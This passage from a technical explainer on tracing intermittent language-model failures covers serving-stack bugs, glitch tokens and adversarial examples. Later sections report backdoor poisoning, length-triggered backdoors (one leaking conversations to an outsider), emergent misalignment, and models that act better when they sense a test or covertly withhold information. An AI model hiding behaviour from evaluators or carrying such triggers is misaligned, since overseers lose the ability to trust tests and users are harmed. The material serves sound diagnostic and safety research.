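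Besides varying the batch size, a server may process a long prompt in chunks or reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same text. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, another serving program, by comparing the full lists of token scores bit by bit. On Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four configurations matched in every comparison. On Google's Gemma3-4B, all four produced mismatches in every kind of test. One vLLM configuration matched in 193 of 296 comparisons across batches and in none of 90 when the chunk size changed. The paper's own system matched in all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, but it runs more slowly than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang.

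A mismatch in the last bit need not change any tokens, so these counts overstate what users would notice. Qin and colleagues point out that a system can satisfy their definition of determinism and still compute the wrong scores. Determinism still helps diagnosis, because a failure that used to appear or disappear depending on traffic now recurs whenever an engineer repeats the request with the same random seed, the number that fixes the random draws.

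### Three bugs at once

Rounding normally shifts scores by tiny amounts, but a defect in the serving stack can produce grossly wrong output just as irregularly. In early August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's model, Claude, was giving worse answers. The reports looked like ordinary complaints at first, and the company didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping bugs.

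The earliest was a routing error. From 5 August, 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for a new version able to read up to a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic over its servers sent many more short requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in this period had at least one message misrouted. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. A user who retried in the same conversation would therefore probably reach the wrong server again and keep seeing failures while others saw none, which explains why the reports contradicted one another.

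On 25 August Anthropic introduced a second bug when it misconfigured its servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. An optimisation meant to save time occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not fit the text. Some users who asked a question in English found a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and others got obvious syntax errors in code. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

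The third bug's history began in December 2024, when engineers noticed that the TPU version of Claude sometimes dropped the most probable token at a temperature of 0, and added a workaround. The model computed its probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32-bit numbers to save time. Two parts of the program could then identify different tokens as the most probable, which caused the most probable token to be dropped. In late August 2025 (Anthropic gives both the 25th and the 26th), the engineers deployed a rewrite that fixed this mismatch and removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary.

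The workaround had been hiding another fault. The software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens quickly, and this method was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens. A compiler bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The symptoms also changed with the operations that ran before and after it, and with whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next.

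Anthropic confirmed this bug on Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change on 4 September. It rolled back the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after user reports consistent with the bug. Its engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change anyway. They then replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which by then added little overhead.

### Why the evaluations missed them

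Before a release, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety tests and tries the new version with a small group of users. The company says these evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too much on noisy evaluations.

A rough calculation shows how easily noise could hide the routing error. Suppose that Claude answers 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly, but only 60% when a request goes to the wrong server. Misrouting 0.8% of requests, the early rate, then lowers the score by 0.16 percentage points, and misrouting 16%, the rate in the worst hour, lowers it by 3.2 points. On a benchmark of 500 questions, two independent runs of a healthy model typically differ by about 2.5 points, so even the larger drop could be mistaken for chance. Each run would need about half a million questions for the smaller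 drop to be twice the size of a typical chance difference.

A larger benchmark would not have helped if its requests never passed through the faulty router. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems, and it has added a check for unexpected characters in the output. Diagnosis was also difficult because each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints pointed to no single cause. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change.

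### A bug that needed an idle hour

A second series of complaints, in March and April 2026, concerned Claude Code and two related products. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the problems did not affect the company's programming interface (API), which other developers use to access the same models. This pointed to the software around the models. Three changes caused the problems, and because each affected different users at different times, together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline.

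On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering, because long reasoning sometimes made the interface seem frozen. The company reversed this deliberate trade-off on 7 April after users objected. On 16 April, it added a system prompt instruction limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. Engineers then used a broader set of evaluations to measure the effect of removing individual lines from the system prompt. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

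The change of 26 March contained a bug. When a user came back to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to avoid processing it again. Instead it deleted reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working but had less and less record of why it had done what it did, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. A similar loss of earlier reasoning had made gpt-oss-120b's runs collapse in the MD5 experiment. The deletions probably also made some Claude Code users reach their usage limits unusually fast, since the software could no longer reuse stored results.

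An hour's gap between two messages triggered this bug, and the text of a prompt doesn't show such a gap. A developer who copied the failing request into a new session would have seen it succeed and might have called the failure intermittent. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other, a change in how Claude Code displays the model's reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use exactly the version that customers get.

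### How often is the serving stack at fault?

People who run open models on their own machines must assemble the serving stack themselves. In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 705 failures that users of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models had reported on GitHub before 23 April 2025. Two researchers independently labelled the symptom and cause of each failure. The program crashed in 61.1% of cases. Another 239 cases (33.9%) involved wrong behaviour without a crash, most often garbled, repetitive or otherwise poor text.

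In the study by Yu and colleagues, most defects in the tokenizer (the software that converts text into tokens and back) and related text processing produced wrong output, but most wrong output had other causes. The study calls wrong output a "distinctive signature" of these defects, and 41 of the 51 showed it. Those 41 made up only 17.2% of the 239 wrong-output cases, fewer than were caused by incompatible software (67) or incorrect settings (63). Garbled text is therefore a reason to check the versions and settings as well as the tokenizer. Of the 51 defects, 37 concerned the control tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends.

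The paper concludes that users struggle mainly with deployment rather than with flaws in the models. This result is partly due to its method, because none of its categories of cause covers behaviour that a model learned in training. The sample also includes only problems that people reported to the developers, and a user who gets a confident wrong answer may not file a bug report. The counts are useful for deciding what to check first in a broken installation, but they cannot show what share of all failures comes from the model's weights.

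### Separating the weights from the serving stack

Diagnosis starts with the logged request. The log needs the exact tokens that reached the model, the sampling settings, the random seed, the software version and the server, because the text the user typed is only part of the input. An engineer can then resend the request many times, to the same server and to others. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI's team for Codex, its coding agent, extended the feedback command so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the hardware that ran it. If a request fails on one machine and never on the others, the model's weights are probably not the cause.

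The next check is to run the same weights on a reference implementation, a separate installation that the engineer has reason to trust. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes this comparison for Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. In a test of about 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service produced roughly 1,290 valid tool calls, while the same model on vLLM produced 218. The engineer then built the prompts by hand and sent them to a lower-level interface that skips vLLM's formatting. Most of the failures disappeared, which showed that the formatting had caused them.

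Two defects were damaging the prompt. vLLM was discarding an option that adds a marker for the start of the assistant's turn, so the model continued the conversation as plain text. It also converted empty messages into a list, which the formatting template then printed into the prompt as code. A third defect occurred after the model answered, when vLLM rejected calls whose identifiers differed slightly from the expected form. After the fixes, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000.

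More than 300 calls were still invalid, and some of them used tools that the request had not offered. The engineer attributes this to the model itself. The problem is hidden on Moonshot's service, the reference, because a component called the Enforcer allows only tokens that fit the tools on offer. Someone who simply compared the two services would therefore have blamed vLLM for a fault in the weights. A reference is useful only if it has no filters or corrections, or if the engineer knows what they do.

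Comparing token probabilities gives more detail than comparing whole answers. The engineer feeds the reference the failed answer up to the bad token and checks what probability the reference gives that token. If the reference also makes it the most likely choice, the cause is in the weights or the prompt. If the reference gives it 2%, ordinary sampling can explain a failure in one run out of 50. If the reference gives it almost no chance, as it would a Thai greeting in an English answer, the fault is probably in the serving stack. The engineer still has to check the prompt separately, because a reference given the same malformed prompt may well make the same mistake.

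Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, make this comparison sharper by fixing the random seed. Serving programs commonly sample by adding a random number $g_i$, multiplied by the temperature $T$, to each token's score $z_i$ and taking the highest total. The seed determines the random numbers, so a trusted copy of the model with the same seed should nearly always choose the same token. For each token $t$ that the server produced, the method computes how far it falls short of the copy's choice:

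$$\delta = \max_i (z_i + T g_i) - (z_t + T g_t).$$

The gap is zero when the two agree, which they did on more than 98% of tokens in these experiments. Karvonen and colleagues could tell within 300 tokens whether a server had compressed the weights to 4-bit numbers. They also simulated a bug that picked at random among the model's top 2 or top 32 tokens 1% of the time. When they allowed for ordinary differences between types of GPU, the average gap no longer revealed the top-2 bug in one of the three models, but measures that give more weight to rare large gaps did. The average alone can therefore miss an intermittent fault.

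Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* offers tests for companies that host Moonshot's models. Moonshot built the tests after finding that many poor benchmark scores came from wrong sampling settings. The tests target different parts of the stack. For example, mathematics problems with very long answers expose errors in stored results and damage from compressed weights that short tests would miss.

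Once the evidence points to the serving stack, engineers can revert recent changes one at a time and measure the failure rate after each. The Codex team removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn on new code for some of the traffic, and tested each type of hardware separately. It found no single large cause. Some older machines performed slightly worse, and a bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may produce made it switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The symptom resembles Claude's stray Thai words, but the cause was different. The team also compared the tokens that several months of software versions had sent to the model and found only two extra line breaks, which had no effect on performance.

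When several faults overlap, reverting the change that caused one of them may only lower the failure rate, so engineers who wait for complaints to stop could wrongly conclude that the reversal did nothing. If either of two changes is enough to cause the failure, reverting one has no effect until the other is gone. Reverting a change can also hide a fault without repairing it. For example, going back to Claude's older sampling code would have restored the workaround that had concealed the compiler bug since December. If the failure survives every reversal, and an unfiltered reference also produces it from a correctly formed prompt, the fault is in the weights.

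## What kinds of input set off a fault in the weights?

When a failure persists after every change to the serving stack, the next step is to find which feature of the input triggers it. That feature can be as small as a single token or as broad as an impression that the conversation is a test. Small, concrete triggers are easier to search for because a tester can list every token in a model's vocabulary but not every topic or situation.

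### Tokens that training hardly touched

Developers build a model's tokenizer before they train the model, and often on different text. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from very short pieces of text and repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces that often occur together. A string that occurs often enough in the tokenizer's data becomes a single token. If that string hardly occurs in the model's training data, the model never learns to handle the token. Such a "glitch token" can make the model produce garbled or irrelevant text. Many glitch tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary are usernames or parts of usernames.

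The fault is in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input and output. In most models, training adjusts a token's input embedding only when the token occurs in the text. The embedding of an absent token stays near its small starting value, unless the developer uses weight decay, which shrinks it towards zero at every step. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) used this to find suspect tokens from the weights alone, by looking for the smallest input embeddings.

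Some models use the same embeddings for input and output, and there the method needs a change. Every training step lowers the scores of tokens that were not the right answer, which pushes all the unused tokens in a common direction. Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of tokens that never occur in text to get a reference vector $u$, and compute how far the embedding $E_i$ of each token points away from it:

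$$C_i = 1 - \frac{E_i \cdot u}{\|E_i\|\,\|u\|}.$$

A small distance makes a token suspect. Land and Bartolo then prompt the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% of tokens, and count a token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% on every prompt. They checked this shortcut on OLMo, a model with public training data. They found 175 under-trained tokens in the top 2%, and only 16 more when they tested the whole vocabulary of about 50,000.

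In most models, 0.1–1% of the vocabulary was under-trained. Comparing models that share a tokenizer gives good evidence that the cause is a mismatch between the text used to train the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose developers trained both on the same text, had 10 under-trained tokens among 993 suspected ones. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but different training data, and had more than 170.

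Glitch tokens still occur. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in ten open models and classed an average of 14.88% as glitch tokens. They also cite reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. But their definition is much wider than Land and Bartolo's, because it includes any token that the model fails to repeat, spell or count the characters of, and language models often miscount the characters of ordinary words. By this definition, 17% of Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary counts as glitch tokens, whereas Land and Bartolo confirmed only 556 tokens, or 0.4%, in the closely related Llama3 8B.

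However, many of the failures that Tang and colleagues counted do depend on the token. When they split each glitch token's text into smaller pieces, using whichever split worked best, the models passed all three tests for 85% of the glitch tokens.

The trigger is a specific token, not a sequence of letters, so the same letters can work normally when they are tokenized differently. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but "Infrastructure" is a separate token that works normally. In another example, a model asked about an icon library described a game about building forts, because the library's name was a glitch token. When a space was added to the name, the model described the library correctly. Ordinary tests seldom include glitch tokens, but a developer can test every token because the vocabulary is finite.

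### Small changes spread over an image

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained why such inputs exist in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Suppose that an image classifier's score for some class is a weighted sum $w \cdot x$ of the pixel values. An attacker who may change each of the $n$ values by at most $\epsilon$ does best to move every value in the direction that raises the score, which then rises by

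$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n,$$

where $m$ is the average size of the weights. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and the attacker changes each value by 1% of its range, the score rises by about 20. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by only 0.04, so testing with noisy images will not reveal the problem.

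Neural networks aren't linear, but their common building blocks are nearly linear over short distances, so the calculation is a fair guide to what happens near a given image. With text, an attacker can't change a word by 1%, so they have to swap characters or words, or add a string, and search for the combination with the largest effect.

Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the alterations exploit patterns that people can't see but that do predict the right answer in natural photographs. They altered small photographs of ten kinds of object so that a trained classifier assigned each one to a randomly chosen class. They then relabelled each photograph with that class, so a picture of a dog might now be labelled "ship". A new network trained only on these pictures classified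 63% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The visible content of the training pictures bore no relation to their labels, so the network must have learned from the alterations.

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the classifier is doing what its training objective rewards, which is using any pattern that predicts the label. It fails only in the sense that people wanted it to rely on things they can see. Their argument doesn't cover every case. Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learned nothing useful about real photographs, and those look more like the result of plain defects. Repairing such a defect need not lower accuracy, whereas removing a pattern that helps prediction usually will.

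### Patterns that the model learned by accident

Most adversarial alterations work only on the image the attacker computed them for. A natural trojan works on many inputs, as a planted trigger does, although nobody planted it. For example, a model might recognise cows partly by the grass that surrounds them in most photographs. Some of the fullest evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, to detect planted triggers. Detectors built for TrojAI kept flagging certain models that nobody had tampered with. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), examines whether these false alarms had a cause in the models.

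The evaluators listed the clean models that at least half of the competing teams had wrongly called poisoned. Over 12 rounds, they found 126 among 1,730 clean models, or 7%. In most rounds the share was between 4% and 14%. The listed models had often undergone more adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples to make a model resist them. In one round, half of the listed models came from just one of 11 datasets. That dataset may have taught the models bad patterns, or the detectors may have performed poorly on it. Reese and colleagues don't claim to know which.

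For a more direct test, the evaluators looked for triggers in clean models. They computed patches that would make a traffic-sign classifier misread as many images as possible. The smallest patches covered 5–15% of the sign. Random noise or a picture of an unrelated sign hardly ever worked at that size, so the effect depended on the patch's pattern. In poisoned models, many of the most effective patches reproduced the planted trigger. Excluding these, patches worked about as well on clean models as on poisoned ones. They were less reliable than the planted triggers, which TrojAI had designed to work almost every time.

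Reese and colleagues also tried to find natural triggers by name. They trained a model to identify buildings and facilities in satellite images, and compared its error rates within one class when some irrelevant attribute changed. Let $p$ be the error rate on the $n$ images with the attribute, $p'$ the rate on the $n'$ images without it, and $p^*$ the rate on all of them. The score for the attribute is

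$$S = \frac{p - p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n'}\right)}}.$$

In a single comparison, chance would rarely produce a score beyond about 2 in either direction. For military facilities, images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 scored −14.3 against all other hours, and images from map zones 36 to 40 scored −15.5 against all other zones. The researchers tried many time windows and reported the most extreme score, but that alone would not produce scores this far from zero.

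The two results may have the same cause. The method assumes that the attributes are independent, but time and place probably aren't. Zones 36 to 40 run from 30 to 60 degrees east. If the timestamps are in universal time, as is usual for satellites, 8:00 is mid to late morning there, when many imaging satellites pass overhead. The "trigger" could be a region whose bases look distinctive, with the hour only correlated with the region. A tester could separate the two by comparing hours within one region.

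There is less evidence on language models, because Reese and colleagues planted the triggers in their experiments on them. The best-known candidate for a natural trigger in a large language model comes from outside their research programme.

### Politically sensitive topics

That candidate is DeepSeek-R1's tendency to write less secure code when the system prompt mentions a politically sensitive topic. CrowdStrike built its prompts from two optional parts, a context (such as a healthcare provider) and a geopolitical phrase (such as "based in Taiwan"). The phrase "based in the USA" is a control, and so are several others. "Tracking malicious hackers" differs by one word from "tracking Chinese hackers", and "run by the Islamic State" can show whether any disreputable client lowers code quality. The contexts and phrases allow 225 combinations, including those that omit one or both parts. CrowdStrike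 tested 121 of them but has not published which ones.

CrowdStrike's headline comparison is between a 27.2% rate of vulnerable code when the prompt mentions both an industrial control system and Tibet, and a 19% baseline when it mentions neither. Code for industrial control systems might be less secure wherever the system is, so the most useful comparison would be with prompts that mention an industrial control system but no location, for which CrowdStrike gives no figure.

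In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked for a complete web application in a prompt about Uyghurs that combined several of the sensitive terms. Every version had severe security holes, and 35% of the versions stored passwords insecurely. Similar requests for a football fan club's website also produced flaws, but CrowdStrike describes them as much less severe. This contrast is stronger than the one for Tibet, but the Uyghur and football requests differed in more than their topic.

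CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training to follow political rules may have led the model to associate these groups with negative qualities, which affected its work for them. It calls this a possible case of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow behaviour changes a model's behaviour in unrelated areas.

The link has at least two other possible explanations. It could come from pretraining, if web pages that mention these groups contain worse code or hardly any. It could also come from distraction. Some of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning was about whether helping Falun Gong was against policy, and this may leave less reasoning for security. The Islamic State prompt should then make code less secure too, probably in Western models as well. If political training is the cause, weights saved before that training should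 show no effect.

DeepSeek made a smaller model by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and CrowdStrike found that this model often showed even stronger biases than R1. Since Llama is American, the bias may well have come from R1's answers. This is some evidence that the bias doesn't come from web text alone, though CrowdStrike gives no rates for the smaller model.

Whatever its cause, this trigger is broad and weak. Even with the Tibet prompt, the judge found no vulnerability in nearly three-quarters of the answers. A programmer who saw one bad answer would have no reason to suspect the word "Tibet", and only comparing hundreds of runs could reveal the difference.

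### Planted phrases

An attacker who can add documents to the training data can choose both the trigger and its effect. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch.

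Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high for text that is hard to predict, and considered a rise of 50 enough to make the damage noticeable. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

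A likely reason is that if the trigger phrase doesn't occur in the clean text, adding twenty times more of that text still gives the model no examples of normal behaviour after the trigger. Larger models also learn more from each example. It is unknown whether the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant for models much larger than 13 billion weights. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn, but the result also held when the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that changes the output language.

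A backdoor can also use abilities the model already has. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* found that between three and six of the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger were also among the ten most involved in the output language. The poisoned data may therefore only need to link the trigger to an existing ability, which would make the backdoor easier to learn and harder to separate from normal behaviour.

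Studies disagree on how closely an input must match a planted phrase. Souly and colleagues found that models nearly always behaved normally when given phrases that looked similar to the trigger. Microsoft, whose researchers built the scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, reports that fragments of a trigger often work and that in some models a single token of it is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words set off the planted behaviour, wherever they appeared in the prompt.

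Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a near miss, since testing a fragment of the trigger is different from testing a similar-looking phrase. The training data probably matter too, because a model does not learn to distinguish near misses from the trigger if its training includes none. When near misses also set off the fault, an investigator can reproduce it without guessing the exact phrase, but ordinary users are also more likely to set it off by accident.

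### Planted lengths

A trigger can be the length of the input rather than any of its words. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoors of this kind. A language model has to track the order of its tokens, so information about position, and therefore length, is always available inside the network. The researchers trained models to misclassify texts above a certain length, within a range of lengths, or at one exact length. On four small open models, all three versions had an attack success rate (the share of inputs meeting the condition that produce the planted behaviour) above 96%. Ninety poisoned examples were enough for an average success rate of 91%.

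To find out what the network was responding to, Wen and colleagues changed the position numbers of the tokens without changing the text. They gave texts of 30 to 60 tokens to a model with a threshold of 90 tokens. The model assigned the attacker's label to 24.2% of them, which is how often that label was correct. Adding 40 or 80 to every position had no effect, nor did adding blank tokens that the model ignores. Doubling the spacing between positions raised the rate to 81.7%, and tripling the spacing raised it to 100%. The trigger was therefore the distance between the tokens that the network attends to, not the input's length itself.

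These backdoors have imprecise boundaries because the network represents neighbouring positions similarly, so a text one token short of the target length sometimes sets off the fault. Training on harmless examples just outside the range sharpened the boundary but made the backdoor slightly less reliable. Unlike a rare phrase, the relevant length occurs in many clean texts. Adding 100 texts of that length with correct labels reduced the success rate of the exact-length trigger to 78%, while the threshold version stayed at 95%.

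A fault triggered by length is hard to diagnose because a conversation can gradually become long enough to set it off. As a proof of concept, Wen and colleagues demonstrated a backdoor of this kind in which ordinary messages eventually made the model try to send the conversation to an outsider. The failure would disappear in a new session, like the Claude Code bug that appeared only after an idle hour, but here the fault is in the weights.

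Other planted triggers are even less like a fixed string. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) is about backdoors that depend on who is speaking, and it cites others that are set off by several short strings scattered over a conversation or by fine-tuning the model. In the last case, a developer sets off the fault by fine-tuning a downloaded model, so tests of the original weights will not show it.

### Conditions that the training data never state

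CrowdStrike suspected emergent misalignment in DeepSeek-R1, but an experiment on GPT-4o demonstrates it more clearly. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model on 6,000 coding requests with insecure answers that did not mention the security holes. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The effect disappeared when the training requests said the insecure code was for a security class, although the code was the same. The model had apparently learned something about the intention behind the code as well as the code itself.

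The researchers then trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a particular phrase was present. This model gave misaligned answers to the unrelated questions about half the time with the phrase and less than 0.1% of the time without it. A developer who checked its values with ordinary questions would have found almost nothing wrong. Someone who knew the phrase but tested only code would have found the insecure code and missed the misaligned answers. The experiment only partly supports CrowdStrike's conjecture that political training led to bad code, because in GPT-4o the effect ran the other way, from bad code to bad values.

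In that experiment, the trigger, at least, appeared in the training data. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) describe cases in which neither the trigger nor its effect did. They call these inductive backdoors, because the model infers both from its existing knowledge. In one experiment, they trained a model to pursue the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the later films of that series. When they told the model that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, in which the character is a killer, it adopted murderous goals. None of the training examples contained that year or those goals.

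A developer could read every example in such a dataset without finding anything to remove. Some methods of finding a backdoor would not help either, because they rely on the model having memorised poisoned examples that contain the trigger, and this dataset has none. An investigator would have to work out what the examples have in common and how a model might generalise from them, which is much harder than looking for an odd phrase.

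An abstract trigger seldom turns up by chance in a model's own output, even when the training data contain it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional series such as Harry Potter. When the model wrote freely 512 times, only one text was related to the trigger. It was a neutral question about a book title, which would not have set off the backdoor because the trigger is the attitude, not the subject. A filter for particular words would not catch every way of expressing that attitude.

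### Signs that somebody is testing the model

A model may also behave differently when the input looks like a test. The year backdoor imitates this with a date, but a trained model can detect subtler cues, such as an implausibly convenient opportunity to cheat, fictional company names or a question in the style of a known benchmark. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness". This ability is not a fault in itself, but it becomes part of one if the model behaves well because it recognises a test and would otherwise behave badly.

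One way to measure whether a model can tell a test from real use is to show it transcripts and ask which kind each one is. Needham and colleagues (2025) did this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rank the test as more test-like in 83% of pairs, compared with 92% for people. This shows that a model can tell the difference when asked, but not that it does so unprompted.

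A second measure is how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be under evaluation. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. The count misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down, and it may also include remarks that don't affect what the model does next.

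Researchers can check for such an influence by altering the reasoning and watching the behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo did this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study of covert actions such as secretly withholding information. Making a model reason that it was being evaluated reduced covert actions, and making it reason that it was not increased them. The study also reports that a new training method cut covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also mentioned evaluations more often, so some of that improvement may be due to better recognition of tests.

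By 2026 the problem was limiting what outside testers could conclude. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reports that Apollo tested early versions and found no blatant misalignment. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

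How much a clean result loses depends on how many tests the model recognises. Suppose that it recognises a share $a$ of them, fails at a rate $r_1$ when it recognises a test, and fails at a rate $r_2$ when it doesn't. The tester observes

$$a\, r_1 + (1 - a)\, r_2,$$

while users, whose requests don't look like tests, experience $r_2$. If the model never fails in a test that it recognises, and it recognises 20.6% of them, the tester still sees about four-fifths of the true rate. If it recognises 95%, the tester sees one-twentieth. A failure that affects 2% of real requests would then appear in 0.1% of tests, and a tester who ran 1,000 of them would have a 37% chance of seeing none.

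More tests of the same kind would bring the tester's estimate closer to 0.1%, not to 2%. Comparing results from tests the model recognised as tests with results from those it didn't would help, but only if the researchers can tell which are which, and the model's written reasoning is an incomplete guide. Tests miss a fault triggered by a planted phrase because they don't contain the phrase. With evaluation awareness, the test itself triggers good behaviour, and misbehaviour may be the model's default everywhere else.

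The kinds of trigger compare as follows, where an ordinary test means a few thousand typical prompts scored for failures.

| Trigger | Origin | Specificity | Visibility to ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glitch token | Text used for the tokenizer but scarce in training | One token | Low, but a developer can test the whole vocabulary |
| Small alteration of an input | Predictive patterns that people can't see, or quirks of the network | Often a single input | Almost none, since random changes rarely work |
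| Natural trojan | Accidental patterns in the data | A broad feature that works some of the time | Moderate, if testers compare error rates between groups of inputs |
| Sensitive topic | Uncertain, perhaps a side effect of political training | A broad topic with a small effect | Low without many runs and matched controls |
| Planted phrase | Poisoned documents | One phrase, sometimes also fragments or other words | Almost none |
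| Planted length | Poisoned examples | A range of lengths with blurred edges | Good if the tests include inputs of that length |
| Abstract condition | Poisoned examples, or inference from harmless ones | A meaning or attitude, in many wordings | Low |
| Signs of a test | Apparently a side effect of training | Many different cues | Low, because the test supplies the cue for good behaviour |

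## How are triggering inputs found when the failure to look for is known?

An investigator often knows what a failure looks like before knowing what causes it. Users may have reported, for example, that a model writes insecure code or abandons a correct answer as soon as someone objects. A program or a second model can then check each answer for that failure, which allows an automated search to try far more inputs than a person could. Search methods differ mainly in how they choose the next input.

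### What a clean random test rules out

The simplest method is to draw prompts at random from ordinary use. If the model fails on a share $p$ of such prompts, the chance that $n$ independent runs show no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

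After 3,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be one in 1,000 requests. A service that handles a million requests a day would then fail 1,000 times a day.

The rule assumes that each run uses a freshly drawn prompt. If the 3,000 runs are 150 prompts repeated 20 times each, up to 2% of prompts could still contain a reliable trigger. The rule also assumes a perfect grader. If the grader misses a fifth of the failures, the bound rises from $3/n$ to $3.75/n$.

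The prompts also have to resemble real requests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a direct way to do this. Developers take conversations from an earlier deployment, remove identifying details and have the new model write the next reply, which is then graded. They can then estimate the failure rate before release and later compare it with the rate users experience. The method is hardest to apply to agents that use tools, because the files and websites in the original conversation may have changed since.

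Replaying real conversations doesn't help much with planted phrases. It works better than random guessing only if the phrase is one that people write, like "Current year: 2024". If a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a fixed five-token trigger is one of $100{,}000^5 = 10^{25}$ sequences. At a million random guesses a second, trying that many would take about 300 billion years. Longer prompts help only a little, since a random text of 1,000 tokens contains 996 five-token sequences.

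A directed search needs some sign that an input is close to a trigger. If part of a phrase makes the failure slightly more likely, the search can keep that part and vary the rest. If only the complete phrase has any effect, every wrong guess looks the same and the search is no better than random testing.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

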